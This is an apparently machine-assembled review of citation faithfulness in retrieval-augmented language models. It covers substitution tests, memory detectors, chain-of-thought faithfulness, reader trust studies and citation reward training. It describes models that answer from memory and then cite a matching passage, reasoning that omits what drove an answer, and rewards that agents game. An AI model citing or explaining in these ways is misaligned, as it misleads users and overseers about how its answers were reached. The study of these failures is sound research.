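The four larger models cited sources for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a citation about where the claim came from. In this experiment, a reader who opened the cited passage would at least find a different number there, but with unedited passages the number would usually match and the reader could not tell that the claim came from memory.

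The rate rises with size within the Qwen family, but most of the evidence for this comes from the two smallest models, and the intervals for the three largest overlap. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B has almost twice the rate of a Qwen model of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B had lower rates on two other datasets (4.5% and 2.4%), but each is based on only three or four memory claims.

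None of the models Abbas and colleagues tested has more than 15 billion weights. The test requires only control over the passages, so researchers could also run it on larger commercial models whose internals they can't examine.

### How far the number moves

The rate depends heavily on how far the false year is from the true one. The main results come from the middle row of this table.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
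|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The original questions and passages were the same in all three rows, so the two models' use of those passages was also the same. The larger changes only made the false year less believable. A model that rejects a 19th-century date for a modern film is behaving sensibly, and its refusal is little evidence of whether it would have used an accurate passage. Abbas and colleagues accept this, and say that the rate is better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence". They regard the smallest change as the closest to a test of where the answer came from, which makes 4.6% and 8.5% better estimates for these two models than the headline figures.

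Qwen2.5-7B's rate also depended on the prompt, rising from 5.4% with no worked examples of cited answers to 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that examples make the model cite more readily, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. That would explain why there were more memory claims, but not why they made up a larger share. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

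### The titles that nobody edited

The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the software mistakenly replaced the number in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

Human annotators exposed the problem. They disagreed with the automatic classification in 18 of 97 cases, and the problem caused 15 of those disagreements. Abbas and colleagues then edited the titles as well and began excluding cases where the number appeared in the question.

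| Model and dataset | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The uncorrected rates all fell between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues at first mistook this consistency for a real finding. Other substitution experiments can have the same error, because the original fact may remain in a title, a caption or a link. Any remaining copy makes the model appear to rely on memory more than it does.

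### The model that objected

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the answer in the edited passages but questioned it, which the test had not allowed for. For example, when the edited passages said that the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, the model gave the date as December 20, 2029, cited two passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error.

Abbas and colleagues count an answer as an objection only if it gives both the false number and the true one and questions the source. Qwen2.5-14B produced 140 such answers, a quarter of its cases. Llama-3.1-8B produced five, Qwen2.5-7B one and the smaller models none. Objections became more common the further the false year was from the true one, rising from 43 cases with the smallest change to 193 with the largest. About four fifths involved an ordinary past year that contradicted only what the model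 had memorized, so the objections were not just a reaction to dates in the future.

These answers drew on both the passages and the model's memory, so they fit neither category. Abbas and colleagues class them as coming from the passages, because the model reports the passages' number. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, and counting them all as memory would raise it to 47%. Three annotators later judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic one 83% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while objecting to it, which the annotators tended to class as memory.

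An objection is more useful to a reader than either plain answer, because it gives the passage's number, cites the passage where that number appears, and warns that the model has conflicting information. An objection also shows that a model may treat edited passages differently from ordinary ones, which makes its behaviour in the test a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Detecting memory without editing the passages

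Substitution requires a new answer for every claim, so it is too slow for routine use, but it provides labelled examples for testing faster methods. Abbas and colleagues compared ten faster methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen memory claim than to a randomly chosen passage claim. AUROC is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC across the six models |
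|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed number when the context is removed | 0.79 |
| The same change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of individual passages, including leave-one-out | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

The best methods run the model with and without the passages and compare its predictions at the disputed number. If the model was already nearly certain of "1977" without the passages, adding them has little effect on that prediction. A score for the whole sentence is weaker because it averages this difference with those for a dozen or so other tokens that carry no information about the source.

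Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507. They argue that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer, whereas substitution makes the model choose between two answers. The low score shows that the two kinds of test give different results about which claims came from memory, but it doesn't show that substitution is right, because the labels themselves came from substitution.

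Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment models, and none did better than chance. They attribute this to language models choosing citations that agree with their claims, which explains the result well for ordinary answers but not here. The edited passages contradicted the memory claims, and for Qwen2.5-7B none of the 35 cited passages contained the number in the claim. A simple search for the number would have separated most of the cases. The entailment model gave memory claims slightly higher scores on average than passage claims, so it evidently did not detect that the numbers differed. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in these particular checkers, separate from the limit that even a perfect checker has with unedited passages.

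The 0.79 is also somewhat optimistic, because it applies only when the detector is given the number to examine. When the detector had to scan every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Why warnings would mostly be false alarms

A product could use such a detector to warn readers that a claim probably came from the model's memory. Suppose a detector catches three quarters of the claims that came from memory and wrongly flags a fifth of those that came from the passage, roughly as good as the best detectors in the comparison. The table shows how it would classify 1,000 claims.

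| Claims from memory | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 196 | 7% |
| 80 | 60 | 184 | 25% |
| 160 | 120 | 168 | 42% |
| 400 | 300 | 120 | 71% |

In every row, the detector catches three quarters of memory claims and wrongly flags a fifth of passage claims. At a memory rate of 8%, close to that of Qwen2.5-7B, 1,000 claims include 80 from memory and 920 from the passage. The detector correctly flags 60 of the memory claims and wrongly flags 184 of the passage claims, so about three in four warnings are false. It also misses 20 memory claims, so readers would be misled about the origin of 204 claims, compared with 80 without the detector.

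Abbas and colleagues found the same problem with their real detector. If missing a memory claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile only when

share of warnings that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two errors are equally bad, warnings help only when more than half of them are correct. The highest share of correct warnings for any of the six models was 45%, so on ASQA every warning policy made the system's account of its sources less accurate overall.

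The two errors probably aren't equally bad, since a false alarm only prompts someone to check a sound citation. If missing a memory claim is five times as bad, the required share falls to 17%. Abbas and colleagues found the largest benefit at this ratio, a 46% reduction in the weighted total of errors on Qwen2.5-14B. But this required warnings on 35% of all claims, so many that readers might soon ignore them.

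A better detector would help, but the signal it relies on is limited. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims. In the substitution test, 13.2% of these came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims whose number it could not produce. Having memorized a fact makes a model more likely to rely on memory, and the detector picks this up. But the model still followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 claims, and the detector's AUROC across all 220 was only 0.65. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector measures whether the model had memorized a fact, not whether it answered from memory.

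### Answers without a planted conflict

Either the passages or the model's memory could supply the answer, so substitution makes them contradict each other to show which one the model used. In ordinary use, though, they usually agree. A model that answers "1977" when five passages say 1952 might have taken "1977" from those passages if they had been accurate. A model that dates the iPhone to 1967, as its passages do, might normally take the correct year from memory and use the passages only because they conflict with it. The test would wrongly count the first model as relying on memory and the second as relying on the passages, so it isn't clear whether the published rates are too high or too low.

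Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such experiments confuse where an answer comes from with how a model settles a conflict between sources. They avoided conflicts by making only one source available. They first tested whether a model could name something, such as a person or place, without a passage. If it could, they removed the name from a Wikipedia passage and had the model complete a sentence about it, so the answer had to come from memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the passage.

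They then trained a probe to tell the two cases apart in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. A probe is a simple classifier, here applied to the model's internal activations as the model begins its answer. It scored above 0.9 out of 1 on new examples of the same kind and was 92% to 99.6% accurate on two other sets of questions. A classifier given only the text scored about 0.65, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of the probe's success.

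This seems to conflict with Abbas and colleagues' finding that measurements taken while the passages are in the context carry almost no information about where the answer came from. But they measured only the model's output probabilities, and they note that its internal activations could contain more.

When both memory and the passage were sufficient, the probe classed 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. That leaves about 13% from memory, very close to the 13.2% that Abbas and colleagues found among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could make without passages. The match may well be a coincidence, since the studies used different questions and the substitution rate changes with how far the false year is from the true one.

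The probe may also have learned to detect whether the answer appears in the passage, rather than whether the model took it from there, because in the training data the answer appeared in the passage whenever the passage was the source. Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The probe's score dropped to 0.72, which is better than chance but suggests that the answer's presence influences it. The probe may therefore class a passage as the source too often when the passage states the answer. Brink and colleagues can't check the 87.1% directly, because their method of labelling answers works only when one of the two sources is missing.

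## When it matters that a citation is faithful

Detectors can't yet reliably determine whether a claim came from the passage it cites. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think the passage only needs to support the claim, whatever produced the claim. Wallat and colleagues think a citation should also show how the model reached its answer.

### The case for support alone

A citation lets a reader check a claim. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) lists this first among the benefits of citations, because readers often can't verify a text without knowing where it came from. Thoppilan and colleagues had a similar aim for LaMDA. Raters who apply the AIS test compare a sentence with its source and ignore the model that wrote it.

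People often write from memory and add the source later, as when a historian writes down a date she remembers and then looks up the reference. The footnote doesn't mislead anyone, since a reader who follows it will find the date. The document is equally good evidence for the date whether the historian opened it before or after writing.

Support is also easier to check than faithfulness, because anyone who has the answer and the passage can check it. Checking faithfulness requires access to the system, and the available tests can disagree.

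### The case for faithfulness

Wallat and colleagues are concerned about readers who can't easily check whether a cited passage supports a claim. Legal and medical documents are complex, and someone who doesn't know the field may wrongly think a passage supports a claim. That reader may still know whether to trust the institution that published the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore want systems to guarantee that the model used the documents it cites, so that users can judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. When a claim comes from the model's memory, they would have the model either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

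This argument has a gap. If a health institute's leaflet supports a claim, a patient can rely on the institute for that claim even if the model never used the leaflet. A guarantee that the leaflet supports the claim would serve this patient as well as a guarantee that the model used it.

Faithfulness matters more to someone judging the system as a whole. A model that takes its claims from the leaflets should be about as accurate as they are, but one that answers from memory and then finds a matching leaflet is only as accurate as its memory. The second model's well-supported answers are a poor guide to what it will write when no leaflet matches.

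Faithfulness also matters to whoever has to correct mistakes. Suppose a hospital finds an error in one of its leaflets and replaces the leaflet. If the citations are faithful, the hospital can identify the answers that the error may have affected, and has reason to expect the new leaflet to change them. If the model answered from memory, the new leaflet may not change its answers. Worledge and colleagues similarly argue that corroborative sources can expose a false statement but give developers little help in correcting the model's behaviour.

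### Five passages that agree and five that split

Two invented cases illustrate a limit of support checks. In both, a patient asks an assistant whether grapefruit juice is safe with a certain tablet, and the system retrieves five passages. The model gives the answer it memorized in training, that the juice is safe, and cites passage 4.

| | All five agree | Three to two |
|---|---|---|
| Passages 1, 2 and 3 | The juice is safe | Avoid the juice |
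| Passages 4 and 5 | The juice is safe | The juice is safe |
| Answer | The juice is safe [4] | The juice is safe [4] |
| Citation recall and precision | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Is the citation faithful? | No | No |
| What the patient doesn't learn | The answer came from memory | The answer came from memory, and three passages advise against the juice |

The patient receives the same sentence and the same passage in both cases. When all five passages agree, the missing information hardly matters, because a model that relied on them would have given the same answer. When they disagree, the patient needs to know about the three warnings, which the support check doesn't reveal because it only compares the claim with the cited passage.

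A faithful citation may not reveal disagreement among the source passages. Suppose a patient asks about a tablet, and a model that has memorized nothing about it takes its answer from the fourth of five passages and cites that passage. The citation is faithful, but the patient doesn't learn that three of the five passages disagree. A model that answered from memory but mentioned the disagreement would be much more helpful.

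Wallat and colleagues list four requirements for good citations: correctness, faithfulness, appropriateness and comprehensiveness. None clearly requires the model to mention the warnings. They use "comprehensiveness" to mean that citations cover the key points in the answer, not that the answer covers the key points in the retrieved passages.

A system could address the problem more directly by comparing the claim with every retrieved passage and alerting the reader to any that contradict it. It could do this without identifying which passage the model used, but it would need a checker that detects contradictions. The entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tested did not detect when a passage gave a different number from the claim.

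Their experiments don't show how often models cite selectively in this way, because the researchers edited every passage to give the same false number. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results on conflicts between memory and passages also depend on how researchers write the conflicting text. Models readily accept a coherent alternative account when it is the only one they receive, perhaps partly because it is more persuasive than a text with only a name swapped.

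### Can a passage confirm a claim it did not produce?

A passage that agrees with a claim can help confirm it even if the passage did not produce the claim, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they write that citing such a passage directs the reader to "evidence lacking confirmatory power". When two witnesses give the same account, the second adds more if they did not copy the first.

Some invented figures make the point clearer. Suppose that the model's memory is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions like the one about grapefruit juice, each passage is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Before any search, yes and no are equally likely. Once the model has answered from memory, the odds that its claim is true are 4 to 1. When a reader learns that a passage agrees, the odds become

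new odds = old odds × P(agreement | claim is true) / P(agreement | claim is false)

Suppose a system retrieves five passages, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing with a true claim and a 10% chance of agreeing with a false one. If the system picks one passage at random, that passage is nine times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. If the system instead searches all five for one that agrees, it will nearly always find one for a true claim, but it will also find one for 41% of false claims (1 − 0.9⁵). It is then only about 2.4 times as likely to find an agreeing passage for a true claim as for a false one.

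| What the reader knows | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| The model answered from memory | 80% |
| The model copied its answer from one passage | 90% |
| The model answered from memory, and a randomly chosen passage agrees | 97% |
| The model answered from memory, then found at least one of five passages that agrees | 91% |
| The model answered from memory, and two of five passages agree | 31% |

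A passage the model didn't use can therefore confirm a claim better than one it did, because the reader then has two independent pieces of evidence. The passage loses most of this value if the model picked it because it agrees with the claim. In the three-to-two case, a patient who understood how the model chose its citation would put the chance that the juice is safe at 91%, but the chance given all the evidence is 31%.

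The calculation also depends on the passages being independent. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* points out that several retrieved copies may come from one article. If the three warnings repeat one article, they count as one passage against two, and the chance that the juice is safe rises to 97%. If passages 4 and 5 both copy an old leaflet that the model also memorized, the memory and the two passages count as one source against three, and the chance falls to about 1%.

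Neither a support check nor a test of faithfulness would detect that the model had memorized the old leaflet, since both are limited to the passages in the context. Detecting this would require tracing the model's memory to its training data.

### What a faithful citation leaves out

Even a faithful citation identifies only the evidence that the model used, not what the model inferred from it. Suppose a model is influenced by all five passages in the three-to-two case and concludes that the juice is safe. It might have preferred passages 4 and 5 because they are newer, because a drug regulator wrote them, or because they came last in its context. The citations would be the same in each case, although only the first two are good reasons.

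Wallat and colleagues' definition requires a cited passage to support the claim, so the model could not faithfully cite the warnings it considered and rejected. A patient who wants to know why the model rejected them needs an explanation as well as citations.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models specially trained to do this are called reasoning models. A model might write that passages 4 and 5 are more recent and should take priority. The patient could check the dates, but might still not know whether the model based its answer on them.

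### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Two studies from 2023 established that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with features of the prompt that the models never mentioned in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and found that models relied heavily on it for some tasks and very little for others. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

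Reasoning models seem to do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a test that found three of them, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. The test used multiple-choice questions and only one kind of hint, in which the prompt encourages the model to agree with the user. Wallat and colleagues cite other research in which reasoning models changed their answers in response to subtle hints but did not mention the hints in their reasoning.

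Planted hints are artificial, so they may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers. A model might say "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, each time with a plausible argument. At least one argument must be wrong, and a bias towards "yes" could explain both answers better than the arguments do. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on these tests too, but not entirely faithful.

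In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) removed individual steps from models' reasoning about clinical cases. Only about 10% of the steps had a causal effect on their own, and removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it made it worse. This fits the idea that models often justify an answer they have already reached. But removing one step at a time, like removing one passage at a time, can miss the effect of steps that duplicate each other, so more than 10% could have contributed.

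*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used activation patching to measure how strongly an appeal to authority in the prompt affected a model's answer, then compared this with whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the appeal. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.006). However, the researchers tested only 32 pieces of reasoning, which they had selected for strong patching effects, and they don't regard the result as evidence that acknowledgment and influence are unrelated.

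These experiments mostly concern hints or reasoning steps, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a test for retrieved documents. A model forecasts events using news articles, and the researchers remove one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. They average the forecast over three attempts and measure how much it and the written reasoning change. If removing an article moves the forecast by more than five percentage points but leaves the reasoning unchanged, the article has a "stealth influence". The same method could show whether the three warnings about grapefruit juice affected a model whose reasoning never mentioned them.

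### How citations affect readers' trust

Wallat and colleagues assume that citations increase trust, and acknowledge that the effect of misleading ones needs more testing. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this on 303 people recruited online. Each person asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant search results, and others were random links from searches for earlier participants' questions.

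| Citations shown | Average trust rating |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Citations raised trust slightly, and five had no clear advantage over one. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised the trust rating by 0.39 points. Combining their coefficients gives an increase of only 0.13 points for random citations. That increase could easily be due to chance, though they conclude that even random citations increase trust. Their analysis also treats 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes all the effects look more certain than they are.

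The relevant citations were not faithful either. GPT-4 wrote each answer first, and the researchers' software then searched Google with the finished text to find pages to cite. Participants trusted these answers more, even though the cited pages could not have influenced what GPT-4 wrote. But the participants didn't know this, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have cared.

A larger study suggests that people are poor at telling good citations from bad ones. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on a website that showed visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asked which they preferred. For about 800 conversations, a language model classified each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with votes, with coefficients of 0.29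 and 0.27. An answer with one unit more of either, on the study's normalised scale, would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched answer. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Visitors also preferred longer answers, which tend to have more citations of every kind. Many of the irrelevant citations led to pages on related subjects, or to pages that differed only subtly from the claim, so a visitor who opened them might still not have noticed the fault.

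People asking about research seem more discerning about citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations. They also marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. Judges can spot such a mismatch without opening a source, so they might still miss a claim that the cited source doesn't support.

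### How often readers open the sources

The case for support alone assumes that somebody checks. Three studies measured how often readers do.

| Study | People | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* | 900 American adults using Google in March 2025 | Clicking a link in an AI summary | 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
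| Ding and colleagues | 197 people who received citations | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | 12 students using nine AI assistants | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking it | At most about 22% and 12% |

The true rates of checking may be lower than the last two rows suggest. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, hovering over a citation only displayed the web address, and some people may have done it by accident. Pew's figure, however, could be slightly too low, because it counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries a few weeks after the searches. Many Google searches are also for things nobody would bother to verify.

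In Ouyang and Narechania's small study, participants rarely opened the references, even though their task was to judge whether the answers were accurate. Their average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the assistants.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. They may have checked because they already doubted the answers, or checking may have made them doubtful. Finding a random link did not noticeably reduce their trust in later answers.

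Readers who don't open the sources get little of the intended benefit of citations, and faithful citations wouldn't necessarily help them more. Someone who asks about grapefruit juice and never opens passage 4 mainly needs a correct answer. An independent check of all five passages would do more to ensure the answer is correct than evidence that the model used one of them.

Whether unfaithful citations mislead these readers depends on what they think a citation means. A trust rating doesn't reveal this. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behavior of accepting or rejecting an answer. Researchers could measure reliance by giving two groups the same answers and passages, telling one group that the model wrote each answer from the passage and the other that the model wrote the answer first and found the passage afterwards. If the second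 group accepted fewer answers, that would be evidence that readers treat a citation as an account of where the answer came from.

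## Training and designing models to cite what they used

Developers can try to make citations faithful by changing how they train the model, how it selects each word, or what the rest of the system gives the model and shows the reader. There is good evidence that some of these changes make citations support the model's statements better, but much less evidence that they make the model cite the passages it used.

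### SelfCite: rewarding citations the claim depends on

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned context ablation into a score for citations. Suppose the model has written a claim r and cited a set of sentences E from its context C. The system removes text from the context and recalculates how probable the original claim is:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

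sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Necessity is high if the claim becomes much less likely once the cited text is gone. Sufficiency is near zero if the claim stays about as likely when only the cited text remains, and negative if it becomes less likely. The reward is the sum of the two scores. Since log p(r | C) cancels,

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Scoring a citation therefore takes two runs of the model and no human labels.

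In an invented example, a model with five passages in its context assigns a probability of 80% to the claim that the 1958 wave in Lituya Bay was taller than the Empire State Building. Passage C gives the height of the wave, passage D gives the height of the building, and the other three give neither.

| Cited | Probability without the cited text | Probability with only the cited text | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
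|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 20% | 2.08 | −1.39 | 0.69 |
| C and D | 5% | 80% | 2.77 | 0 | 2.77 |

Citing C alone does well on necessity, because the comparison depends on the height of the wave, but badly on sufficiency, because C doesn't mention the building.

The reward does not penalize unnecessary text. Citing all five passages would also score 2.77 if the claim had a 5% probability with no passages. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded most candidate citations longer than 384 tokens.

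They first used the reward to select citations, sampling ten from the model for each claim and keeping the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 questions to prefer answers with the selected citations over the same answers with the original ones. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer, and at first the model simply learned to cite more text. Its citation F1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, fell from 64.1 to 60.5. After the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations so that both versions cited the same amount of text, F1 rose to 71.5.

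The next table gives averages over five datasets. All the SelfCite versions start from LongCite-8B, a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned to cite sentences.

| System | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Trained with SelfCite | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Trained, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
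| Anthropic's citation feature, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 | 88.8 |

These scores measure whether the cited sentences support each claim, as judged by GPT-4o. Chuang and colleagues say citations should identify the text the model used, but did not test for this separately. Their training also does not reward the model for taking more of its claims from the context, since the two answers in each training pair make the same statements and differ only in their citations.

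Abbas and colleagues tested their own versions of the two scores against the results of their substitution experiment. Across six models, the average AUROC was 0.59 for necessity and 0.67 for sufficiency, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high reward is therefore only weak evidence that a claim came from the passages.

### Why known facts score low on necessity

Suppose the model has memorized that the wave was taller than the building. It still gives the claim a probability of 80% with all five passages, but removing passages now barely changes that probability.

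| Cited | Probability without the cited text | Probability with only the cited text | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78% | 78% | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| C and D | 76% | 80% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

As with other ablation tests, a model that read and compared both heights could get the same scores as one that ignored the passages.

Citing both passages still ranks first, but its lead has shrunk from 2.08 to 0.05. That gap is small enough that an irrelevant effect of deleting text, such as a change in the wording around a sentence, could reverse the order. SelfCite's reward is therefore least informative for well-known facts, where post-rationalisation is most likely.

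### Rewards that post-rationalisation can earn

Instead, most recent work on training search and research agents to cite sources rewards citations that support the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a typical reward. A language model judges whether the cited text supports each claim (recall) and whether the text contains relevant information (precision), and the reward for the claim is the F1 score of the two. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. If a factual claim needs a citation and lacks one, its recall is 0.

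| What the model does | Recall | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a claim from a passage and cites the passage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes the claim from memory and cites a passage that supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes the claim from memory and leaves it uncited | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Because post-rationalisation earns the full reward and leaving the same claim uncited earns nothing, this reward encourages a model to find citations for claims it generates from memory. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses a similar reward but adds a term for citing only sources the agent retrieved. It calls the support score "faithfulness", so readers comparing systems need to check what that word means in each paper.

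Rewarding models for citations that support their claims is still worthwhile. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite a cell for each step of their reasoning. Training one model without the reward for citing cells that justify each step lowered its score on that measure from 0.977 to 0.117. The model still cited real cells in the right format, but its choice of cells was essentially random. Its answers improved slightly (F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.635), so a developer who tracked only answers and format would have missed the problem.

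*REFACT* (2026) also found that rewards for format and correct answers gave only small, inconsistent gains. It adds a reward for citing enough facts to answer the question. This reward resembles sufficiency, but it depends on what the cited text contains, so a model can earn it without using the text.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed a stricter support reward for agents that answer questions requiring several searches. Suppose the question is where the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* was born. A language model first splits it into two facts to establish: who played the Joker, and where that person was born. A fact counts toward the reward if:

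- the agent's final response names the people, places or things involved,
- the cited pages support the fact, and
- the fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

An agent that gives the wrong final answer earns nothing. If the answer is correct,

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (agent's share of facts established / highest share in the group)

where the group consists of several attempts at the same question. An agent that establishes four of ten facts, when the best attempt establishes eight, earns 0.85.

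Each part of the reward prevents a way of gaming it. Without the check on connections, agents learned to find things that matched one fact but were unrelated to the answer. Zhang and colleagues also counted at most 20 cited pages, so agents could not increase their reward by citing everything they found.

They compared two versions of a 30-billion-weight agent on questions that both could answer, each with about ten facts. The agent trained with the new reward supported 6.6 facts on average, while the one rewarded only for correct answers supported 5.3. Before either kind of training, the agent supported 6.2. Answer-only rewards therefore reduced support here but left Khan and Bhuyan's planting results roughly unchanged. The new reward also improved accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, from 18.9% to 24.8%.

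An agent can still earn the full reward by remembering that Heath Ledger was born in Perth and then searching for pages that confirm it. The search is useful because it might reveal a mistake, but the citations would only show that the agent confirmed its answer, not how it reached it.

Judging support also takes a lot of computation. *Thomson* (2026), which describes training for a research system, reports that extracting the claims takes several calls to a judge for every attempt. The developers therefore extract them once and reuse the list for every reward that needs it. They also accept a claim that follows from other claims the judge has already verified, which avoids penalising sound inferences.

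*ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a small model for finding the paper that an author cited in a published passage. The model starts with a finished sentence and looks for a source. This skill could help repair missing citations, but post-rationalisation also requires it.

Yu and colleagues, who built document content into citation markers, also trained their model to attend to earlier markers as it writes, so a marker can influence the text that follows it. Their tests measured answer quality and citation support, so they don't show whether the cited documents influenced the claims.

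### Teaching a model to report what it used

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) comes closer to rewarding faithfulness. Its method, CREDIT, trains a model to report whether a passage influenced its answer, and checks for that influence by asking the same question without the passage. On FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice questions with passages, the paper compares the model's reports before and after training.

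| | Credits the passage when it influenced the answer | Credits the passage when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 65% |
| After training (three runs) | 86–92% | 21–38% |

If passages influenced half of the answers, about 60% of the model's credits would be correct before training, and between 69% and 81% would be correct after it. The trained model would also more often fail to credit a passage that had influenced its answer.

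The training did not carry over well from one kind of influence to another. A model trained only to report the influence of users' suggestions credited influential passages 15% of the time. The ablation-based labels are also less reliable when the model already knows the answer, because removing a passage it used may not change its output.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test in training. The system would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage and penalise the model if the citation moved there. This would take few resources because it needs no judge, but they have not tried it. It could teach a model to stop choosing citations by matching words, but not to stop answering from memory.

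### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changed how a model selects words without training it further. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for every token, once with the context and once without, and favours tokens that the context made more likely. If c is the context, x is the question and the answer so far, and y is a possible next token,

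new score of y = p(y | c, x) × (p(y | c, x) / p(y | x))^α

The method then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives the model's ordinary output, and higher values give the context more weight. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the context contradicted the model's memory.

In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, an early Llama model still answered "Two", because its training data was out of date. The table applies the method to invented probabilities, with α set to 1.

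| Next word | Without the document | With the document | After context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | 50% | 15.5% |
| Three | 10% | 40% | 79.5% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The document makes "Three" four times as likely, so its score is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. It makes "Two" less likely, so that word's score is 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.31.

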